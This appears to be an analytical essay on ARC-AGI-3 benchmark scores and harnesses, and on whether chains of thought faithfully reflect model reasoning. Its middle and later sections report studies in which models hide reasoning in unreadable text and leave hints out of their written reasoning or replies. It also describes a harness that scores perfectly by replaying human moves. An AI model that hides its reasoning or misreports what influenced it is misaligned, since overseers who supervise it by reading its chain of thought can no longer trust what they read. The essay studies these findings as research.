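The score measures how efficiently a player learns, not just how many games it completes. If a typical successful person takes $h$ actions to finish a level and a model takes a larger number $a$, the model scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, however much the model computes between them. Unfinished levels score zero and later levels count for more.

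When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation wanted official scores to reflect models without special preparation for these games. Its paper describes one harness, or scaffold, that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying the recorded moves of human players, which requires no intelligence from the model.

In the other example, researchers at Duke University built a more general harness. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concludes that success with such a harness doesn't carry over to games its builders haven't seen. But the paper doesn't list the game with the 97.1% score among the builders' three targets, so the harness seems to have carried over unevenly. The high score also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and enter moves well enough to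 win.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI complained in July that the official harness for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and kept only the record of moves with brief notes (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part of it too, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn.

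OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it also uses in ChatGPT. One keeps the private reasoning available from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises a history that has grown too long instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet objects to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer.

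In September the foundation tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the Semi-Private set, which it keeps unpublished. It used two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness adds the features OpenAI had asked for, preserving the private reasoning between requests and compacting long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

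| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best for each harness and come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points when both harnesses run at max effort and 45 points when both run at high effort. The run that scored 99.9% cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

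In the Standard harness, Astra did better with reasoning effort set to "none" than to "low". One possible explanation, which would fit OpenAI's diagnosis, is that at "none" it reasoned in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at "low" some of the reasoning was private and was lost. But at "none" there should be little private reasoning for the Provider Adapter to preserve, and the gap between the two harnesses is still over 60 points, so compaction or some other difference probably matters too. The published scores don't separate these effects.

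The Provider Adapter contains no information about the games. It keeps the model's own earlier work, so it doesn't supply cues to the answer, as Clever Hans's questioners did. The people who tried the games also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so in that respect the Provider Adapter makes the comparison with them fairer.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. The foundation thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to win under the Standard conditions by deciding for itself what to write down. Separating the two is reasonable, but it means the Standard score depends on taking good notes as well as on working out the games.

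OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark because it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The model achieved that result with the Provider Adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might later date the creation of artificial general intelligence to about this model. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

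Some of the later confusion came from comparing scores across harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a very large improvement. Live Science describes the Provider Adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW says that any developer can use its features. Both may be partly right if any customer can turn the features on but they work only with OpenAI's models. ARC Prize now labels results from the two harnesses and reports them separately.

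Other companies have since announced high scores with their own harnesses. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16% in the foundation's official test. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the same model completed every level using the company's own software, and argues that models without a harness leave a lot of their intelligence unused. A critic could equally say that the harness supplied the missing intelligence. Strands Agents' result is self-reported, and outside developers don't normally have access to the Semi-Private games.

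In another self-reported result, Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade* describes a small Gemini model that scored 37.33 without notes and 96.42 with notes from a stronger model. If the notes describe the same games, they supply the rules the small model was supposed to discover. That would be much closer to Clever Hans than anything in OpenAI's settings.

Even a perfect comparison of harnesses can't rule out that a model's developer trained it on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that Google's Gemini 3 used the standard code that matches numbers to colours while solving one of their puzzles, although the prompt never mentioned it.

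### A script that prints definitions

A scaffold can also generate many candidates and keep the good ones. tsvibt, the LessWrong writer who defends unclear concepts, argues that this may prove little. A commenter asked whether he would be surprised if a language model solved a mathematical problem by introducing a new definition that people found useful. He replied that he could write a short script to print definitions of topological spaces (sets of points with a notion of nearness) in which every subset with property P also has property Q, taking P and Q from a long list. He guessed that some of the definitions would be new and useful.

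With a list of 200 properties, the script would print 200 × 199 = 39,800 definitions. If the list included "compact" and "closed", one definition would describe spaces in which every compact subset is closed. Topologists call these KC spaces and have studied them since the 1960s. But printing that definition along with 39,799 others is no achievement, because the hard part is recognising which ones are worth studying.

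We can put a number on the selection. Picking one definition out of 39,800 takes log₂ 39,800 ≈ 15.3 bits of information. If a model cut the list to 20 without losing the good one, and a mathematician then chose from those, the model would have supplied about 11 bits and the mathematician about 4. These numbers measure how far each narrowed the choice, not how hard it was to judge. tsvibt said he would be more impressed by a model that could reliably tell valid proofs from invalid ones, which is the kind of skill a filter needs. (His other tests concern new concepts and need separate discussion.)

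The argument is strongest when we see only the successes. If a model's third suggestion is good while the script needs thousands of tries, the model has contributed something by generating candidates. A report that a system found a useful definition should therefore include how many candidates the system produced and who or what rejected the rest.

The same arithmetic applies to games. The ARC Prize Foundation rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. At exactly that rate, a scaffold that allowed 10,000 attempts would solve a level by luck with probability

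$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

The official tests prevent this by stopping a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline for the level.

### The model and the system around it

Shanahan would object to saying that "the model" scored 99.9%. He distinguishes the bare language model, which only predicts likely continuations, from the larger system that contains it. In his example, Alice asks a chatbot which country is south of Rwanda and it answers "Burundi". The network predicts the likely words, while other software presents Alice's question as part of a conversation. Shanahan argues that the bare model doesn't believe anything about Burundi, because it has no way to check its words against the world. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, although for a simple chatbot his answer is no.

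Shanahan finds reasoning harder to settle. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. You can see this without knowing anything about squirgles, so a model's lack of contact with the world is no objection to saying that it reasons. Shanahan suggests placing a model inside an algorithm that enforces the logical structure of an argument. We would have good reason to trust such a system, but its arguments would be valid in large part because of the algorithm.

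On this view, Astra's two scores measure two systems that share a network. But no score measures the network by itself, since some software has to choose the tokens, show the model the game and pass on its moves, so "the model alone" always means the model in the simplest scaffold people have agreed on.

The boundary between the model and its prompt or scaffold also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that chain-of-thought prompting began outside the model and later became part of OpenAI's o1. Someone who credited the prompt in 2022 for the intermediate steps a model wrote would now have to credit the trained model for the same kind of steps. This doesn't prove that earlier models already had the ability, because the later training changed the weights.

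People use outside help too. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga, who is going there too, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. They argue more generally that if we would count a process as thinking when it happened in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside.

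"The Extended Mind" doesn't count every aid as part of a person's mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, consults it easily, trusts what it says, and wrote the entries because he accepted them at the time. Astra's notes meet similar conditions fairly well. ARC Prize quotes one that records the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player is carrying nothing and facing west. Astra wrote this note itself and used such notes to plan its moves. The harness that replays human moves is more like a notebook that someone else filled with solutions.

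In another test, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes and others to handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize says we should credit these results to the model and its tools together, since the people it tested had no such tools. That is right for a comparison with people, but Astra wrote the tools itself, so we can attribute only the decision to let it run code to a human designer.

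Critics of Clark and Chalmers, notably Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, reply that something can help a thinker without being part of the thinking, as a pencil helps a mathematician without doing mathematics. Otto was also already a thinker before he bought the notebook, so even if the argument about him succeeds, it gives us a reason not to disqualify a model for using notes, but no reason to believe that the model thinks.

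### An attribution test

To find out where the work happens, we can keep the scaffold and replace the model. Suppose we have 100 new puzzles, a strong model, a much weaker one, and a generator that makes random legal moves. We also have three scaffolds, each of which raises the strong model's score to 80%. One searches through thousands of possible moves in a simulator. Another gives the model hints from a person who has studied puzzles of this kind. The last one only preserves the model's own notes. All of these numbers are invented:

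| Scaffold | Strong model (%) | Weak model (%) | Random generator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainest possible | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Search | 80 | 78 | 74 |
| Hints | 80 | 72 | 0 |
| Memory | 80 | 15 | 0 |

With the search scaffold, random moves do almost as well as the strong model, so the scaffold is solving the puzzles. The six-point difference could be luck, since there are only 100 puzzles.

A random generator can't read the hints, so they don't help it. If we had tested only that, we might have given the strong model all the credit. But the weak model scores 72% with the hints and 5% without them, so the hints must supply most of what was hard to work out. We could check this with puzzles of a kind that the hint writer had never seen. If the strong model fell back to about 30%, its higher score would have come from the hints.

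The memory scaffold adds 50 points to the strong model's score and only 10 to the weak model's. If the scaffold contained the solutions, it should have helped the weak model more. More likely, the strong model can work out the rules but forgets them in the plainest scaffold, which is what defenders mean when they say a scaffold draws out an ability.

The 80% score can't be divided into a share from the model and a share from the memory scaffold, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a share from its width and a share from its height. If we remove the scaffold, the score drops by 50 points. If we keep it and replace the strong model with the random generator, the score drops by 80. Those losses add up to 130 points, more than the whole score, because the notes are useful only to a system that can write good ones.

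Part of this test has already been run on Astra. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and the harness can't explain that difference because both models used it. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol reached 38.3% and Astra at least 96.7%, though on different sets of games. A random player would have no reasoning to retain. These results look most like the memory row of the table, so the defenders have the better case about the Provider Adapter. The most informative results for the harness behind Strands Agents' reported 99.95% would be its scores with a much weaker model and on games its designers had never seen.

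## Whether the written chain of thought does the reasoning

GPT-6 Astra's scores rose when a harness preserved its earlier reasoning from move to move, so the text it had written was probably useful to it. But text can be useful to a model without being its reasoning. Suppose a model answers 1,692 to 47 × 36 after writing that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282. Someone who calls these lines the model's reasoning could mean any of the following:

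- The model needs the written tokens. If it had to answer straight away, it would get the sum wrong.
- The meaning of the tokens does the work. If the model had written 292 instead of 282, it would have answered 1,702, and a row of dots would not have helped it.
- The tokens truly report what produced the answer. The model really did split 36 into 30 and 6, and didn't just copy a number the user had mentioned.

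A model might need the tokens in its chain of thought only because they allow it more computation, in which case a string of dots would work just as well. Another model might depend on the meaning of every line it writes and still not mention that a hint from the user influenced its answer.

"Faithfulness" usually means how accurately a chain of thought reports what produced the answer, but researchers apply the word to the other claims too. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, calls a chain of thought faithful if the model gives a different answer without it, which only tests whether the answer depends on the tokens.

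### Why a network may need to write things down

A language model's network has a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred. In one pass, each layer revises the vectors for all the tokens at once, using what the layers below it produced, so layer 40 can use a result from layer 39, but layer 1 can't. A single pass can therefore do an enormous number of operations side by side, but only a limited number one after another.

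The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. The obvious way to compute it is to read from left to right and keep a running parity that flips at every 1. For the string 101101 the running parity goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, so the answer is 0. A string of a thousand bits takes a thousand updates, and each one needs the result of the one before. A network with a hundred layers can't make a thousand successive updates in a single pass, but it can write the running parity down. Each 0 or 1 it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass and enters at the bottom layer. On each pass, the network only has to combine the last parity it wrote with the next bit.

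Parity and multiplication both have shortcuts. To find the parity of a string of bits, a network can count the ones in parallel and check whether the total is odd, so nobody can prove that it has to write out intermediate steps. But nobody knows of such a shortcut for working out the final order of five different cups after a thousand rearrangements. The order of the moves matters, so counting them doesn't help.

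In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) work out how much writing out intermediate steps adds to what a transformer can solve. Earlier researchers had proved that a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input gets. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, the cup puzzle is outside this class.

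How much the written steps help a transformer depends on how their number grows with the length of the input, $n$. If it grows like $\log n$, which is about ten steps for a thousand tokens, the transformer gains little. With about $n$ steps, it can follow any process that has a fixed number of possible states, such as the shuffling of five cups, which have 120 possible orders. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of $n$, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which is computer scientists' rough definition of what a computer can feasibly solve.

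Merrill and Sabharwal's proof constructs a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, writing one token for each step the machine takes. In symbols,

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)),$$

which means that if a Turing machine can solve a problem in about $t(n)$ steps, some transformer can solve it by writing about $t(n)$ tokens. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) lists later results that point the same way. In one of them, written steps let a network with few layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need more and more layers as they grew.

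These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them, and Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention. The limits concern inputs of growing length, so a large network may well solve a short puzzle in one pass. But if a model without tools reliably solves long versions of the cup puzzle, it almost certainly needs to write out intermediate steps.

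### Dots in place of words

GPT-3 became far better at school arithmetic when a prompt made it write out its working, which is evidence that it needed the extra tokens. But it might have needed them only for the extra computation they allowed. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by replacing the working with a row of dots.

One of their tasks gives the network a list of short strings of digits, such as 05, 75, 22 and 13. The network must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. Here the answer is yes, because the first digits of 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10, and so do the second digits. Pfau and colleagues trained a small network, with four layers and 34 million weights, on a mixture of examples with written working and examples with dots. With the dots, it got every answer right. A network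 that had to answer immediately fell further behind as the lists grew to 12 items, even after five times as many training steps.

The dots help because each one gives the network another set of vectors to compute with. One dot's vector can hold the sum of 05 and 75, another's can hold the sum of 05 and 22, and so on for every pair. The next layer checks whether any remaining item cancels one of these sums. The network can do this for all the dots in parallel.

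The network learned to use the dots only when the written working in its training examples consisted of independent pieces like these. It didn't learn to use them when later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do when people work something out. Pfau and colleagues also note that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with dots on ordinary question-answering and maths tests.

Larger models from a later generation do gain a little from filler tokens without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy at adding two recalled facts from 21.1% to 24.1%, and that filler made of counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which is consistent with the models using the extra positions to work on the question. These gains are much smaller than GPT-3's gain from written reasoning,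 although the models and tasks differ.

So extra tokens can sometimes help a model even when they have no meaning. But dots can't always replace words, because they are the same for every problem and so can't carry a result from the network's last layer back to its first. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer with dots remains limited to TC⁰, even if the number of dots grows as a power of the input's length. To solve long cup puzzles, a model has to write something that depends on the puzzle.

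The written chain of thought could be in a private code, though. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) mentions work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can hide reasoning in text that people can't decipher. The network can use a token to carry information other than what a reader would take the token to mean.

If a model gets an answer right after a row of dots but not without them, it has done useful computation that nobody can read in the text. This is a problem for supervising models by reading their chains of thought, but it doesn't suggest that the models aren't reasoning.

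### Training on the wrong working

Another way to remove the meaning is to give a network written steps from a different problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) describes such an experiment from Subbarao Kambhampati's lab at Arizona State University. The researchers trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes, using examples that each contained a maze, a standard algorithm's search steps, and the path the algorithm found. They also trained networks on examples whose search steps had nothing to do with the maze.

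These networks found paths about as well as those trained on correct steps, and did better on mazes unlike the ones in training. Networks trained on correct steps beat those trained on solutions alone. But they sometimes wrote invalid steps and then gave a correct path, so their answers can't have depended entirely on the steps being right.

The experiment shows that intermediate text can improve a network's answers without being a valid derivation of them. It is weaker evidence about models like DeepSeek-R1. A network trained only on examples with irrelevant intermediate text is likely to learn to ignore the text's meaning. A language model has learned from a great deal of text in which earlier lines help to predict later ones, so it may use the meaning of its intermediate text even if the maze networks did not.

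*Position* (2025), a paper from Kambhampati's group, argues against treating intermediate tokens as thoughts. It lists assumptions that this habit encourages, including that correct-looking steps cause correct answers and that a longer chain of thought means a harder problem. Both assumptions deserve criticism. During the collapse in the Apple experiments, models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, which is a counterexample to the second assumption.

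Kambhampati has also proposed an explanation for why the tokens help. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that he thinks reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the chain of thought is like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, and the exact words hardly matter as long as they bring back something useful.

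We can test whether the written tokens carry intermediate results by changing one of them. If they do, the answer should change in a particular way. If they only help the model recall stored information, a small change should rarely matter. Suppose a model is halfway through tracking a thousand rearrangements of some cups, and we swap two cups in the last order it wrote. If the model uses the meaning of that line, it will finish with the order that follows from the altered line. If it finishes with the original answer instead, it may have ignored the line, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, so we would also have to read what it wrote next.

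Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short chains of thought from Claude models, inserted mistakes into them and rephrased them. According to Young's summary, how much the answer depended on the text varied a lot from task to task. So the claim that the meaning of the text leads the model to its answer needs testing on each kind of task.

### Which steps matter

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025), a study from Northeastern University and Berkeley, tests whether the meaning of individual reasoning steps affects a model's answers to ordinary maths problems. The researchers disturb one step and measure how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. They do this both with the other steps intact and with those disturbed too, because a step that repeats another will look useless as long as the other is intact.

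Quanta Magazine reports that between 30% and 60% of the chain-of-thought steps had minimal causal effect on the answer. The researchers call these steps decorative. A more recent version of the paper, which covers eleven models, puts the figure at over 30% for Kimi-K2.6 on a set of competition maths problems. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left performance largely unchanged.

By the same measure, many of the other steps did influence the answer. Some of the decorative steps may also have served a purpose. If you check a sum and find no mistake, your answer stays the same even though you really checked it. To find out whether a model is checking anything when it writes "let me verify this", one would have to plant a mistake and see whether the model catches it.

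Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, report much larger differences between models. They remove one sentence at a time from a model's working, show the model what is left, and check whether its answer changes. They also show it each sentence alone and check whether it still gives the original answer. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive or negative, removing a sentence changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time and o4-mini's 88.3% of the time. On school maths the figures were 8.8% and 87.5%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the working most leading models write is decorative, and that reinforcement learning is what makes working genuine.

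There is good reason not to rely on either conclusion, because the prompt still contains the original question and a capable model can answer it again. GPT-5.4 can tell that a review calling a film "very, very slow" is negative, whichever sentence of its analysis is missing. Basu and Chakraborty argue that if several lines of reasoning each led to the answer, such a low figure would imply at least a thousand of them, which is absurd. But rereading the review is enough to explain the low figure.

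The figures for o4-mini are suspicious for a different reason. When it saw the review and a single sentence of its working, it gave its original verdict only 1.6% of the time, whereas a coin toss would match that verdict about half the time. The model is unlikely to have reversed its opinion of nearly every review. More likely, the program that extracted the answers often failed to find one and counted this as a change. Basu and Chakraborty had already corrected a fault in that program on another task, which reduced the figure for Claude Opus from 73% to 3.5%.

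The evidence about reinforcement learning is weak too. Basu and Chakraborty classify Grok-4's reasoning mode as not trained this way, but its developer hasn't said so. They base the label on how the model behaved in their tests, so they can't use that behaviour to show what the training does. The versions of DeepSeek-R1 they tested are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's output, without using reinforcement learning on them. They also cite Han and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers made chains of thought less faithful.

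### Text or internal states

The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three explanations of why intermediate text helps. The visible text might do the reasoning. The network's changing internal states might do it and only partly show up in the text. Or the benefit might come simply from more computation, whatever its form.

Wang favours the view that the internal states do the reasoning. Researchers have found that a model's internal activity can reveal whether its answer will be right before the model writes it. Others have improved a model's reasoning without written steps by adjusting a few internal features. Some experimental systems pass internal vectors instead of words from one step to the next, and some of them beat written chains of thought on problems that require backtracking.

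The paper's title is stronger than its conclusion. Wang calls the view a default working hypothesis and accepts that the text can do the reasoning when a task forces the model to spell out its steps. Wang also admits that most studies change the text, the internal states and the amount of computation together, so their results can't distinguish between the three explanations. Wang says the hypothesis would be in serious doubt if experiments that held computation fixed repeatedly found that editing the text affected answers more than editing internal states.

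In long serial problems, the text and the internal states each do part of the reasoning. In the cup puzzle, the network works out each new order internally, but an ordinary transformer can return that order to its bottom layer only by writing it. Similarly, someone doing long multiplication on paper multiplies the digits in their head and relies on the paper for the partial results.

### Hints that models don't mention

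A model's answer can depend on every step it writes even when those steps misrepresent why it gave that answer. To test for this, researchers put something in the prompt that could sway the answer, then check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on a new question, and their written reasoning supported that choice without mentioning the pattern.

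*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether models' chains of thought mention what influenced their answers. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning made a model rely on hints more, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This is not very surprising, since rewarding right answers does not directly reward reporting how the model reached them.

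In *Lie to Me*, Young extends the method to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor believed the answer was B. Others said that the model itself had chosen B in an earlier conversation, or that B came from a stolen answer key. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced. The faithfulness rate is then

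$$\frac{\text{influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}.$$

Young applied three methods of judging acknowledgement to the same 10,276 influenced answers. One method searched the chain of thought for phrases such as "the professor suggested". Another did the same and passed unclear cases to a panel of three language models. For the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gives these rates:

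| Model | Phrase search (%) | Search and panel (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4 | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4 | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 93.2 | 96.0 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.5 | 91.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 67.6 | 75.1 | 62.8 |
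| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5 | 67.4 | 60.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9 | 80.2 | 56.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first or seventh for faithfulness, depending on the judge. The judges disagreed most on cases in which a professor had suggested an answer. The search and panel counted 97.3% of these as faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. Young describes a typical disagreement, in which a model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and says that it also arrives at B. A phrase search detects the mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 interprets the text as a claim to have reached B independently.

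The stricter verdict seems right if the question is whether the text accurately reports what produced the answer. The model chose a different answer before the professor's input, so its statement that it reached B independently is misleading. But no person labelled any of these cases, so there is no reliable standard for checking the judges.

Even with a perfect judge, the method couldn't show that the hint's content changed an answer. Young compares one answer without the hint to one answer with it, and adding any sentence to a prompt can change a model's answer. Suppose an irrelevant sentence changed 6% of answers, and a third of those happened to land on the hinted option. The 12 models answered 5,976 questions with the hint about an earlier conversation, so about 120 answers would match the hint by accident, compared with the 650 that Young counted as influenced by it. Leaving the hint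 out of the chain of thought isn't misleading when the hint had no effect. The 6% is hypothetical, because the study has no control with an irrelevant sentence to measure the real rate.

DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 39% in the earlier study to 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A rate measured with misleading hints may therefore be weak evidence of how honestly a model reports the things that helped it.

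Many reasoning models produce a long thinking text and a shorter reply for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked". In the cases where a model had followed a hint, such words appeared only in the thinking text 55.4% of the time and only in the reply 0.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B's replies never contained these words, although 93% of its thinking texts did.

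Part of the gap between 93% and zero must come from length, since a search is more likely to find a match in thousands of words. The list also includes common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which could appear for other reasons. But length is unlikely to explain the whole gap. At least some models seem to write about an influence and then leave it out of their replies.

All of these experiments test for one omission, so whether a model mentions the professor doesn't establish whether the rest of its account is accurate. The exact rates are also uncertain, but both the 2025 and the 2026 studies found many cases in which a model's text left out something that had apparently changed its answer.

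### People also misreport their reasons

In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often don't know what caused their own judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

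Another of their examples closely resembles the hint experiments. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and most of them then found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they had thought of it, they said things like "it just dawned on me". One of them, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging through trees. Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questioning.

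Maier's subjects must have been thinking to solve the problem, but most of them misreported how they did it. An unfaithful chain of thought, like those in the hint experiments, therefore doesn't show that a model isn't thinking.

Some psychologists would object to comparing a chain of thought with explanations given afterwards, because a model writes its chain of thought before it answers. In "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that what people say while they work on a problem is usually much more reliable than their later explanations. If the same were true of models, a chain of thought should be fairly accurate. But the hint experiments find omissions in chains of thought, so writing them before the answer doesn't by itself make them reliable.

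The comparison with people removes one argument against thought in models, but it is not evidence that models think. We accept that Maier's subjects were thinking because we already agree that people think, not because of what they reported.

Fluency alone doesn't make a chain of thought evidence that a model thinks, since a mimic's would be fluent too. The maze networks wrote invalid steps before correct answers, so a correct answer doesn't show that the steps before it are valid. A chain of thought is much better evidence when the model can't have memorised the problem and researchers find that changing a line changes the answer as the new line's meaning requires. If the written steps only helped the model recall an answer, the answer would change that way only by luck.

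Outsiders can't run this test on many leading models because the companies don't show them the raw text. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI has withheld it since releasing its first reasoning model in 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS is an exception, and Young could search its thinking text. When OpenAI announced that a reasoning model had solved a famous problem in geometry, one of its researchers said that anyone could look at the chain of thought. The company had released only a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

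## Evidence from inside the network

A network that has stored its answers can write the same text as one that has learned a procedure, but researchers who have the weights can also examine how the network produces that text. They can record every number it computes on the way to an answer, change some of them, and see how that affects the answer.

Keller and Eisenmann describe the aim using a distinction from David Marr, who held that we need to understand an information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. People built the hardware for language models and chose the training objective, but they mostly don't know what procedure the billions of automatically adjusted weights implement.

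A small network trained on clock arithmetic shows why it matters how a network gets its answers. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes how Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on sums like this, using a larger clock. At first it got every practice sum right but did badly on new ones, so it had memorised the practice sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got the new sums right as well. The researchers examined its internal activity and found that it now placed the numbers on a circle and added by moving round it. Further training then removed the memorised answers. The network's score on the practice sums was perfect before and after the change, so that score alone could not have revealed it.

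### Reading a board, then editing it

The two basic methods are easiest to follow in a network that plays the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3 D3, without giving it the rules or any picture of a board. It learned to put most of its probability on legal moves. Othello has far too many possible games for the network to have stored them all, but it might have relied on patterns in the lists without keeping track of the board.

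To look for a board inside the network, Li and colleagues used probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information off a network's internal activity. To build one for the square C4, researchers would:

1. run the network on many recorded games and save the vector that a chosen layer produces after each move;
2. label each vector with what was really on C4 at that point (black, white or nothing);
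3. train the classifier to predict the label from the vector;
4. test the classifier on games they left out of its training.

The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, or about one square per board.

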